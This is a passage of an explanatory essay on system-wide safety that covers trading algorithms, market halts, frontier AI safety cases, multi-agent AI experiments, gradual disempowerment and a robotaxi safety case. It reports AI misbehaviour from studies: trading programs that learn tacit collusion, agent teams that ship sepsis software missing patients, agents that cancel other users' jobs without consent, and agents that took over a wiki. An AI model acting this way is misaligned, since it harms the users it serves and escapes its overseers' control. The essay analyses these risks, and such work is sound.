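This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading, the programs could tell from the price whether one of them had traded too heavily, and the others responded by trading heavily themselves for a while. The threat of lower profits deterred every program from trading too heavily. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not detect this from the price, but they all became cautious because they learned badly. A program that tried heavy trading and had bad luck would abandon it and rarely try again.

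The second result is more worrying for a regulator because even simple software can produce it. Both would also be hard to prosecute under laws that forbid agreements between competitors, because there is no agreement. A firm could inspect its own program thoroughly and find only that it was designed to earn as much as possible.

These results come from a simulated market and don't show that collusion occurs in real ones. The programs learned over a very large number of rounds, while the market's basic rules stayed the same and no new competitor could enter. Real trading conditions change constantly, and a newcomer who traded heavily could take the profits the others had given up. More capable AI might need far fewer rounds to learn, or might reason its way to cooperation, but it might also find better ways to compete.

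### Limits on firms

Regulators try to prevent such failures partly by controlling what each firm can send to the market. In America, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that are erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them.

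The rule covered almost everything that went wrong at Knight and was already in force, but Knight had not complied with it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The $460 million loss was far larger than the fine and had already given every other broker a strong reason to check its servers.

The European Union's equivalent, RTS 6, has more detailed rules on how firms design and test their algorithms. Firms must monitor their trading in real time and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also test that an algorithm will not contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working in a stressed market. This requirement covers more than the single component, because whether trading becomes disorderly also depends on what other traders do. But a firm can only test its algorithm against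 a simulated market, and it does not know how its competitors' algorithms would respond.

Limits on one firm can also harm other firms. In August 2007, according to Khandani and Lo, losses probably triggered rules that required funds to sell once they had lost a certain amount. Such a rule protects a fund when it is the only one in trouble, but when many funds hold the same shares and follow the same kind of rule, they all have to sell at once. Similarly, a stopping rule that is sensible for one robotaxi can block a road when a hundred cars follow it.

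### Do trading halts work?

Exchanges can halt trading for everyone, whatever caused the trouble. A halt gives people time to look for errors and decide whether they want to buy at the new price. It also interrupts a feedback loop, even if no one knows which firms are part of it.

| Case | Limits on a single firm | A trading halt |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Would probably have contained the loss | Would have stopped the faulty server only in the shares that were halted |
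| Flash Crash | A price limit would have slowed the program, but the sale was deliberate and the seller could afford it | Came just before the recovery |
| August 2007 | May have forced funds to sell | Unlikely to help, because the selling lasted for days |
| Simulated collusion | No limit is exceeded | No sudden price move to trigger one |

Prices steadied as soon as the five-second pause in the Flash Crash ended, but Aldrich and colleagues point out a possible cause other than the pause. During the crash, some published prices for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were increasingly out of date. Shortly after the pause, those late prices began to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and do not rule out that the pause was also necessary.

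After the crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to introduce pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far. Under a later version of these rules, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. A fund's value depends on the shares it owns, so a pause in some of them makes the fund harder to price, and traders who would normally correct a wrong price may stay away. The pauses probably made the whole market harder to trade that morning, even though each made sense for a single stock.

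A halt can even hasten the fall it is meant to stop, because people who fear they will soon be unable to sell have a reason to sell at once. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, shows in a mathematical model how a halt can lower prices and increase volatility as the market approaches the threshold. The two Chinese thresholds were also close together, which gave traders little time to calm down after the first pause.

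America's market-wide halts worked better in March 2020, when 7% falls triggered them on four days at the start of the pandemic. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, although the S&P 500 still closed down 12% on 16 March. Prices were falling because of real news, which a pause could not change. Halts seem most useful when prices fall because buyers are briefly absent, as in the Flash Crash, and much less useful when the news is bad or funds still have to sell after trading resumes.

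### What financial authorities expect from AI

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), warned that firms using similar AI models or data could take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said that trading models might learn to profit from periods of stress and act to make them more likely, or might collude without their managers' knowledge. The first danger has a precedent in August 2007, but the evidence for the others comes mainly from theory and simulations like those of Dou, Goldstein and Ji.

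In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, which examined how authorities could monitor these risks. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of doing so and lacked good data. The report paid particular attention to the few companies that supply the hardware, cloud services and models that many financial firms depend on.

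A firm cannot tell from its own records how many others hold the same shares or will react to the same signal. Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the Flash Crash only because the CFTC gave them confidential records of more than 15,000 trading accounts. Those records showed who had bought and sold, but not which accounts ran similar software. A supervisor worried about shared AI models would need that information before a crash.

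## Do safety cases for general AI systems make the same assumptions?

A robotaxi does one job in one mapped part of a city. A general AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may write software, advise a patient and plan a holiday on the same day, for customers its developer doesn't know. It has no equivalent of an operational design domain (ODD), so whoever writes its safety case knows much less about the setting in which people will use it.

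Developers call the most capable general AI systems frontier models. Safety cases for these models mostly concern rare disasters, such as a model helping somebody to build a biological weapon.

### How the cases are built

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen proposed a procedure with six steps. The developer defines the AI systems and the setting, lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable, justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the whole into subsystems, assesses the risk from each, and finally assesses what could go wrong when the subsystems interact. The argument itself can take four forms:

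- Inability: the model could not cause the disaster even if somebody tried to make it do so.
- Control: the measures around the model would prevent the disaster.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the disaster but will behave as its developer intends.
- Deference: AI advisers whose judgement people have good reason to trust consider the model safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggested that companies and governments could use safety cases to decide whether to release a model.

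Practice has moved in this direction. In April 2025 OpenAI described a process in which an internal group reads one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then judges the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It presents full safety cases as a goal, but says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

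Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not normally make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If he is right, frontier developers are in a weaker position than Waymo, which can count its crashes.

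A robotaxi company compares its car with a human driver, whereas a frontier developer usually claims that certain disasters are very unlikely. That claim can be true whatever else happens to society, so it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that society as a whole is safer, or no less safe, with the model in use.

### The five assumptions

The table restates the five assumptions for a general model and compares them with the two 2024 papers.

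| Assumption | For a general AI model | Treatment in the 2024 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Use stays the same | People give the model about as many tasks, of the same kinds, as the developer expected | Partial: the developer defines the setting and justifies its assumptions about it |
| Failures stay scattered | Copies of the model do not all make the same mistake | Partial: the developer considers how its own subsystems interact |
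| Support is there when needed | People have time to check the model's work | Mainly as one of the developer's safeguards |
| People carry on as before | Workers can still do the job, or at least recognise bad work | Not a step of its own |
| Parts interact no worse than people did | Agents working for different people and companies do not harm each other's users | Partial: the last step covers interactions, but a developer knows little about other companies' agents |

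How much the volume of use matters depends on the argument. If a model really cannot help anyone design a weapon, a million extra users make no difference. An argument from trustworthiness is more fragile. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) sums up a safety test as the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The answer is a rate per input, much like crashes per mile. If each task has a probability p of causing a disaster, and tasks are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in n tasks is:

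P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of failure on each task, p, is one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 million tasks and 63% over a billion. To show with 95% confidence that p is no higher than one in a billion, a developer would need to run about three billion tests without a failure.

Tasks are not independent when copies of one model do them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, simulated 16 agents that each had one job to finish on either of two servers. An agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or making bookings. Server A had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. In one test, nine agents still had jobs to finish, and all nine received correct evidence that A was working. A had room for six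 jobs and B for two. If a agents chose A and b chose B, the number of jobs completed was:

Jobs = min(a, 6) + min(b, 2)

With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and the fullest instructions, all nine agents chose A in all 24 runs. Each time, they completed six of a possible eight jobs and left B idle. Had each agent picked A at random with a probability of 7/9, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average with no extra information. A test of a single agent would have found nothing wrong with choosing A. The experiment is a small simulation in which the worst outcome was a missed deadline, but it isolates the problem well because every agent had correct information.

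Human review is a common safeguard, but it can become less effective as AI agents produce more work. Suppose five engineers can each check 20 changes to a program a day. If their AI agents make 50 changes a day during a trial, the engineers can check them all. If the company then has the agents make 500 changes a day, the engineers can check only a fifth of them, or spend a fifth of the time a full check takes on each. The evidence from the trial no longer applies, even though the model has not changed.

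Reviewers also need the skill to recognise a mistake, and they may lose it if they stop doing the work themselves, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. The same loss would weaken a plan to switch a model off if it misbehaves, because customers would need to manage without the model. Developers can measure a model's behaviour before release, but the loss of skill would happen in other organisations and might take years.

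### A team that checks less than one agent would

Researchers have tested the last assumption, about interaction, most directly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents that used the same model. One agent acted as manager and divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides from a patient's record whether to treat the patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, sending someone home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The test used 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. If the software treats n patients, then:

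Average cost = [4,000n + 500(100 − n)] ÷ 100 = 500 + 35n

An average of $1,000 allows for only 14 treatments, so even perfect software would miss half the cases if it kept to the budget. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' software, which meant 16 or 17 more missed patients per test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single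 agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because their agents were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. The agents mostly kept to their own part of the job. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the software, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole, and having the manager write down the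 safety requirements, usually brought the teams close to the single agent's level.

This resembles the accidents in which every part met its specification, because a programmer who finishes only the assigned module has followed instructions. The study covers one company's models, and its tasks force a conflict between safety and cost. It compares AI teams with a single AI, not with human teams, which also diffuse responsibility. The study is good evidence that a safety result for one agent doesn't carry over to a team, but it doesn't show that AI teams are less safe than the human teams they might replace.

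### One agent each, or one for everybody

Agents may also work for people who want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which several users compete for something scarce. In one arrangement, a single coordinating agent served all of them. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could communicate. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

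| Setting | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

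In another setting, groups of up to 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them made a specific request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it placed the order before the message entered its working context. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the block.

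Larger groups did worse at sharing the computing budget, partly because a smaller share of the agents took part. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total output, so that total would not show the harm to a person whose job was cancelled.

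At the clinic, however, the Opus 5 teams overtook the coordinator once they had better instructions. They were told not to put urgent patients off, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call, and they succeeded in 95% of cases over all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for the coordinator. Only the teams had these instructions, so separate agents may not be better than a coordinator, but they don't have to be worse. The experiment also did not measure one disadvantage of a coordinator, which is that everyone loses service at once if it fails. Like the other two experiments, this one has no human baseline, and receptionists and patients phoning the same clinic might also have made mistakes.

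Paliskara and colleagues relied on AI models to judge whether agents had obtained consent or made things up, and did not check those judgements against people's. This doesn't affect the scores in the table, which software computed from the logs. But it is a small example of AI replacing human review when agents produce more text than researchers can easily read.

### The criticism from system safety

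*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. Following Leveson, Dobbe argues that the field confuses a model's reliability with safety, which engineers can only design into a whole system of software, users and organisations. The experts recommended system-safety methods in the body of their report but not in its summary. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. His case is strongest where a safety analysis has to start from a particular use, because a general model doesn't have one.

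Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, compare AI development with past disasters, including the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. A company makes a similar argument when it uses a model's test scores from one setting to justify using it in another. Kroll and colleagues also describe a model that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It estimated need from past spending. Black patients in America spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were and could direct help to the wrong people even when it predicted spending accurately.

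The best reply is that some hazards are in the model itself, and only its developer is in a position to find them. If a model can give working instructions for a weapon, a school or bank that uses it for something else is unlikely to discover this and could not retrain the model if it did. Kroll and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that good results on tests of bias, robustness or alignment are necessary but not enough to establish safety.

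A wider boundary also has drawbacks. Long (2026), a doctoral student who works with safety engineers at the University of York, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that if the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the designer has to argue about risks it cannot control. For example, a developer cannot show that every hospital will keep enough doctors to check its model's advice, but it can show what the model does when a doctor's question contains a mistake, and state in its safety case that it assumes a doctor will read the answer.

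Westover criticises the boundary for a different reason. He thinks judging each deployment separately misses dangers that don't come from deployment. For example, thieves could use a company's stolen methods to build a dangerous model that the company had decided not to release.

### What the law calls systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risk". *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explains that the term comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire market. The Act starts from a narrower requirement, that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety,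 public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the firms that build on the models.

Some reorganisation risks would fit this definition. If most hospitals came to depend on one advanced model and it began to make the same error everywhere, the harm would come from the model's reach and would spread through many firms. A gradual loss of skill fits poorly, because ordinary models could cause it as easily as the most capable ones. Each developer must also assess the risk only from its own models, so none has to assess the combined effects of all developers' models.

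The code of practice that accompanies the Act narrows the focus by naming four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, and the code mentions the number of users and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources. A developer could therefore include reorganisation but has little reason to put it first.

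California's law leaves less room than the European rules for counting harm spread across many incidents. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how it complies with both, and uses "systemic" there to cover catastrophic risks under California's law as well as the European category. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Many separate errors by reviewers who have lost their skills would not count, even if together they killed far more than 50 people.

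### Losing influence without a failure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Both categories concern the last step before the harm, when a system malfunctions or a person abuses it. The paper adds a third category, structural risk, which arises when AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, if better sensors and data analysis allow a country to locate its rival's nuclear missiles, the rival may fear losing them and launch early in a crisis, even though every sensor works and nobody has misused one. Structural risk is broader than reorganisation risk because it doesn't require a machine to take over anyone's role.

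Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose most of their influence over the future even if no AI system ever turned on them. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
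2. AI will be able to replace people in most of these roles, and competition will push companies and governments to let it.
3. Once institutions need people less, votes, purchases and laws will not be enough to keep them serving human interests.
4. The losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer depend on human workers can use their wealth to change the laws that protect people.
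5. The result could be permanent, because people would no longer have the power to reverse it.

One objection is that people can keep their influence without working, as pensioners do because they own property and vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that courts and parliaments protect pensioners' rights, and that other people still staff those institutions. It is an open question whether those rights would survive if AI did that work too, and the premise about votes and laws depends on the answer.

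A second objection is that AI systems that do what their owners want would also warn them about the danger and help them avoid it. This would help a great deal if people didn't know about the danger, but less if everyone could see it and each company still gained by automating before its competitors. In that case, people would need AI that helps them reach and enforce agreements, as well as AI that gives each of them good advice.

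The argument is about AI that could do both existing jobs and any new ones. Industrial machinery replaced a great deal of labour while ordinary people gained political power, which seems to be evidence against the argument, but those machines also created many jobs that only people could do.

The premises differ greatly in how much evidence supports them:

| Step | What people have observed | What is extrapolation |
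|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people | Robots and AI agents do some work that people used to do | AI takes over most human roles in the economy and government |
| Institutions then serve people less | Some states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are less accountable, though political scientists dispute how general the effect is | The same happens in democracies where citizens can still vote |
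| Automated parts make each other's errors worse | The Flash Crash, and simulated tasks with groups of agents | The losses spread from one institution to another until they affect a whole society |
| The loss is permanent | Nothing comparable | People notice the loss but can't reverse it |

Kroll and colleagues reject this kind of extrapolation altogether, because they think attention to hypothetical future AI distracts from how real systems cause harm. Yet Kulveit and colleagues share their central idea, that a system can fail people while its parts work as designed. Darius and colleagues take a middle course and construct detailed scenarios, such as one in which trading agents in an electricity grid follow each other and make prices unstable. A regulator can learn from such scenarios what to watch for, but not how likely the outcome is.

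Groups of agents have already caused harm outside experiments. Paliskara and colleagues mention one that took over a public wiki. But those agents did something they should not have done, so the incident is evidence of faulty components more than of reorganisation.

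## How to argue for the safety of a reorganised system, and who must do it

The robotaxi company in the invented city wrote down its assumptions, but its safety case assigns nobody to check them. To argue that the whole city is no worse off, somebody has to find the assumptions that the robotaxis could make false, monitor them after launch, and have the power to act when one fails. Engineers and regulators already have methods for this, though each is incomplete.

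### Looking for trouble among parts that work

STPA, the hazard-analysis method that builds on Leveson's work, identifies accidents that can happen even when no component fails. *Engineering a Safer World* supplies the theory, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains how STPA differs in practice from older methods, which were designed to predict accidents that begin with a failed component. In STPA, analysts model a system as controllers, the things they control and the feedback they receive, then look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation.

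Ma and colleagues, who applied STPA and three other methods to their model robotaxi fleet, divide it into four steps:

1. Decide where the system ends, which hazards matter and what must never happen.
2. Draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out which losses each unsafe command could lead to.

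Analysts then look for the causes and write requirements that would prevent them. In step 3 they ask the same questions about every command. The table shows this, with illustrative requirements, for one command in remote assistance, an agent's answer that a waiting car may go.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | All agents are busy, and the car waits in a junction | After 30 seconds without an answer, the car clears the junction by itself |
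| The agent gives it when the car should wait | The agent misreads the video | The agent's answer cannot override flashing lights that the car has detected |
| It comes too late | The road was clear when the agent looked, but a pedestrian has since stepped out | The car checks the road again before it moves |
| It lasts too long | The car applies permission for one junction to the next one | Each answer covers a single crossing |

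A command lost in transmission is as dangerous as one that nobody sent. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* treats the two together when analysing a machine that a remote operator can take over from an automated control system.

The case in the second row has already happened, and it can happen without anything breaking. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes how a robotaxi in Austin asked a remote assistant on 12 January 2026 whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The robotaxi then passed the bus, although the bus's red lights and stop signs were on. Koopman says the assistant triggered the incident. Three human drivers also passed the bus.

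*Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* points out that mistakes by remote assistants have triggered incidents on the road, although the robotaxi industry maintains that these assistants have no responsibility for safety. In STPA, any agent whose answers change what the car does belongs in the diagram, regardless of job title, and somebody has to be responsible for the quality of those answers.

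The hazards an analyst finds with STPA depend on what the analyst includes in the diagram. A diagram with one car and one agent would not reveal the queue that formed in the San Francisco blackout, because each car's wait depended on how many others were waiting for help. *Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation*, by Kamaraj, Domeyer and Lee, applies STPA to the harder case in which several remote operators manage several vehicles. Ma and colleagues modelled a fleet of 100 to 300 cars, but their journey diagram follows one car at a time. They rate a stranded car as a loss of medium severity, which is reasonable for one car but much too low when a hundred are stranded on the same ring road.

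Their most useful proposal here is a "Fleet Operational Design Domain", a set of conditions for running the service that can be stricter than those in which a single car can drive. Their example is keeping cars out of places with unreliable wireless coverage. An operator could use the same idea to limit the number of cars in each district.

STPA can also produce more requirements than anyone can easily use. For something as complex as automated vehicles and their surroundings, it can identify up to a few thousand, according to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), and analysts lack good ways of ranking them. It could lead an analyst to consider the bus passengers, but only if the analyst had included the bus service in the diagram and counted injuries across the city as a loss. Someone would still have to calculate whether the risk to those passengers is large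 enough to matter, because STPA does not estimate how likely or how large a loss is.

### One party's assumption, another party's duty

Once somebody has found an assumption, somebody has to be responsible for it. In a modular safety case, each party writes its own part and states what it needs from the others. If the manufacturer assumes that somebody will clean the sensors every day, the operator has to show in its part that somebody does.

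HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes such a split for low-speed automated vehicles in Britain. The engineering company prepared the framework for the transport department with the University of York and two other partners. The manufacturer submits a case for the vehicle, and the operator, which may be the same company, submits a separate one for the deployment, covering the actual routes, maintenance, staff and incidents.

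The operator has to describe a "target operating domain", the specific place where the vehicles will run, and compare it with the operational design domain (ODD) the manufacturer designed them for. A company could not test its vehicles only in Greenwich and Coventry and then get approval for Milton Keynes. The operator and manufacturer also have to tell each other about changes. HORIBA MIRA warns that a change in operations may contradict an assumption that the manufacturer made but perhaps never documented.

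Splitting the case creates a new danger, because two parties can each rely on the other. Suppose their cases contain these promises:

- Manufacturer: if agents answer within 30 seconds, the cars will send no more than 15 requests a minute.
- Operator: if the cars send no more than 15 requests a minute, agents will answer within 30 seconds.

Both promises can be true, and on a normal day both conditions hold. In a blackout, requests rise and answers slow down, so both conditions fail without either party breaking its promise. At least one of them has to promise something that doesn't depend on its condition. The manufacturer could guarantee that a car will clear a junction without an answer, or the operator could guarantee to take cars off the road before the queue gets too long. HORIBA MIRA recommends the first kind of promise, that a vehicle using wireless data must stay safe when the signal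 disappears.

The framework's three top-level safety goals are less ambitious. They require the vehicle not to cause collisions, to avoid foreseeable ones, and to protect people in and near it. HORIBA MIRA also expects the deployment case to consider traffic flow and emergency services. But the third goal doesn't cover a patient whose ambulance is stuck two streets away, and neither the bus company nor the fire service has its own safety case in which to accept a duty.

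The same approach could help with general AI models. A developer that assumes a doctor will read its model's advice could make this a condition of use, and each hospital's safety case would have to show that its doctors have the time and skill to do so.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a structure for the top of such a case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it considers safety together with other ethical questions, such as privacy and whether benefits and risks fall fairly on different people. It is integrated because it connects these questions to technical evidence, so a reader can trace a claim about people down to a claim about the model. It is grounded in established safety practice, which includes assessing a system in its context and requiring more evidence where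 risk is greater.

For a robotaxi, the case would have to start with who gains and who loses from the service. An author who started there would be much more likely to notice the bus passengers, and the argument would have a place for someone who lives on a bus route that might close. Habli and colleagues intend the structure for both narrow systems and frontier models.

The structure does not settle how to trade one harm against another. Two authors could both follow it and disagree about whether eight fewer injury crashes a year are worth a weaker bus service, but they would have to state the disagreement so that someone with the authority to decide can see it. The structure also cannot supply missing facts, such as how many passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

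### Indicators that give a warning

Crashes and injuries are lagging metrics, which record harm after it happens. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with leading metrics, such as near misses, hard braking, unplanned stops and blocked roads. These events are more common than injuries, so tracking them can reveal a change sooner, and some leading metrics directly measure whether an assumption in the safety case holds.

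San Francisco had such a warning six months before the blackout. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an emergency on 8 June 2025 in which city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders five times. They spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. On the day of the blackout, dispatchers made 31 calls lasting more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, according to the city. A rule requiring Waymo to review its hotline whenever a dispatcher waited more than, say, two minutes would probably have led to a review in June.

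An indicator needs a threshold that triggers an action, and the action takes time to work. During the blackout, the city received the most reports of stuck robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspension stops new trips but doesn't remove the cars already in the road, so the threshold has to be reached well before the situation becomes dangerous.

The action can also do harm. If 300 robotaxis all drive to the depot at once, they may jam the road to it, much as loss limits probably made many funds sell together in 2007. A company should therefore rehearse the action as well as measure the indicator. Indicators also work badly for faults that stop a fleet within a minute, because the harm has already begun by the time the indicator rises.

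### Growing in stages

If a company adds cars gradually, it can find some of these faults while they are still small. D'Agostino and colleagues suggest that regulators could require an updated safety case whenever a fleet reaches a certain size.

For common-cause failures, the length of a stage matters more than the number of cars. Suppose a shared server fails one day in a hundred. The chance of seeing at least one failure in d days is:

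P = 1 − 0.99ᵈ

After 230 days it is about 90%, whether the fleet has 30 cars or 300. A small fleet can therefore reveal this kind of fault while leaving 30 cars in the road instead of 300, provided that it uses the same servers and the company waits long enough.

Other problems appear only at full size. When a system has a tipping point between one stage and the next, success at the first is weak evidence about the second. In the queue example, staff could answer 20 requests a minute and a blackout produced 30. With the same staff, a fleet 60% as large would have produced 18, and no queue would have formed. Coming through a blackout at that size would not have shown that the company could handle one at full size.

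California approves the areas where Waymo may carry passengers, and Waymo largely decides how quickly to expand into them. On 14 August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, cleared the company to operate in the rest of the Bay Area, in Sacramento and across Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with preparations in San Diego. *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (CBS News, 2026) also describes rides there as a future service.

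The state can also reverse a stage, as it did in November when it barred Waymo from freeways. Reversal works well when the harm ends once the cars stop driving, but it would not restore a bus route that had already closed.

### Stress tests for a city

A stress test estimates what would happen in a crisis that hasn't happened yet. Bank regulators, for example, have banks calculate their losses in an imaginary recession. A city could give its robotaxi companies a similar problem, in which the power fails in a third of the city at 5 p.m. on a winter Saturday, the mobile network slows down, and a fire starts. Each company would have to show where its cars would be after half an hour, who would move any that blocked a fire station, and how long a dispatcher would wait on the phone.

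In a similar proposal, San Francisco asked the commission to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to make companies test them with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, if an agency requests it, on the road. The city is thinking of an earthquake in which gas leaks could start fires while abandoned robotaxis stand on evacuation routes.

A tabletop exercise can show that two organisations each expect the other to move the cars, but not how the software will behave, because the participants have to take the company's word for that. A simulation that runs the real software with hundreds of cars is better evidence. An exercise on the road is better still, but it disrupts traffic and can only be small. All three test only the emergencies that somebody has imagined, so a test based on the December blackout would probably have missed the flat batteries on the Fourth of July.

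### The robotaxi case, rewritten

The invented company's old top claim was that its robotaxis have no more injury crashes per million miles than a competent human driver. This claim becomes a sub-claim in the new case, with the same evidence. The new top claim is that, with up to 300 robotaxis, travel in the city causes no more injuries a year than it would without them. It rests on five further claims, one for each assumption. All the thresholds are invented for illustration.

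| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Action when the company crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: most robotaxi miles replace taxi miles | Share of the safety gain lost to other travel (L), from a monthly survey of 1,000 passengers | L above 0.5 | The company adds no more cars, and the city reviews bus services and road charges |
| Shared faults: after a lost connection, no more than ten cars stay in traffic | Share of cars that park without help when the company cuts their connection in a drill | Below 97% | The company shrinks the fleet until it expects ten or fewer to be stuck |
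| Support: agents answer before a waiting car becomes a danger | Share of requests that wait more than 30 seconds, in each five-minute period | Above 5% | The company takes no new bookings and parks its empty cars |
| Reserves: the city can manage a day without robotaxis | Human-driven taxis that turn out in a twice-yearly call-out | Fewer than 80 | The company pays drivers to remain available, and the fleet stops growing |
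| Interaction: robotaxis do no worse when many are nearby | Unplanned stops per 1,000 miles in crowded districts, compared with quiet ones | More than 1.5 times as many | The company limits the number of cars per district and looks for the cause |

The first measure needs a formula. Let b be the share of robotaxi miles that passengers would otherwise have travelled by bus, and n the share that nobody would have travelled at all. The rest replace human-driven taxis. Then:

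L = 1.9b + 2n

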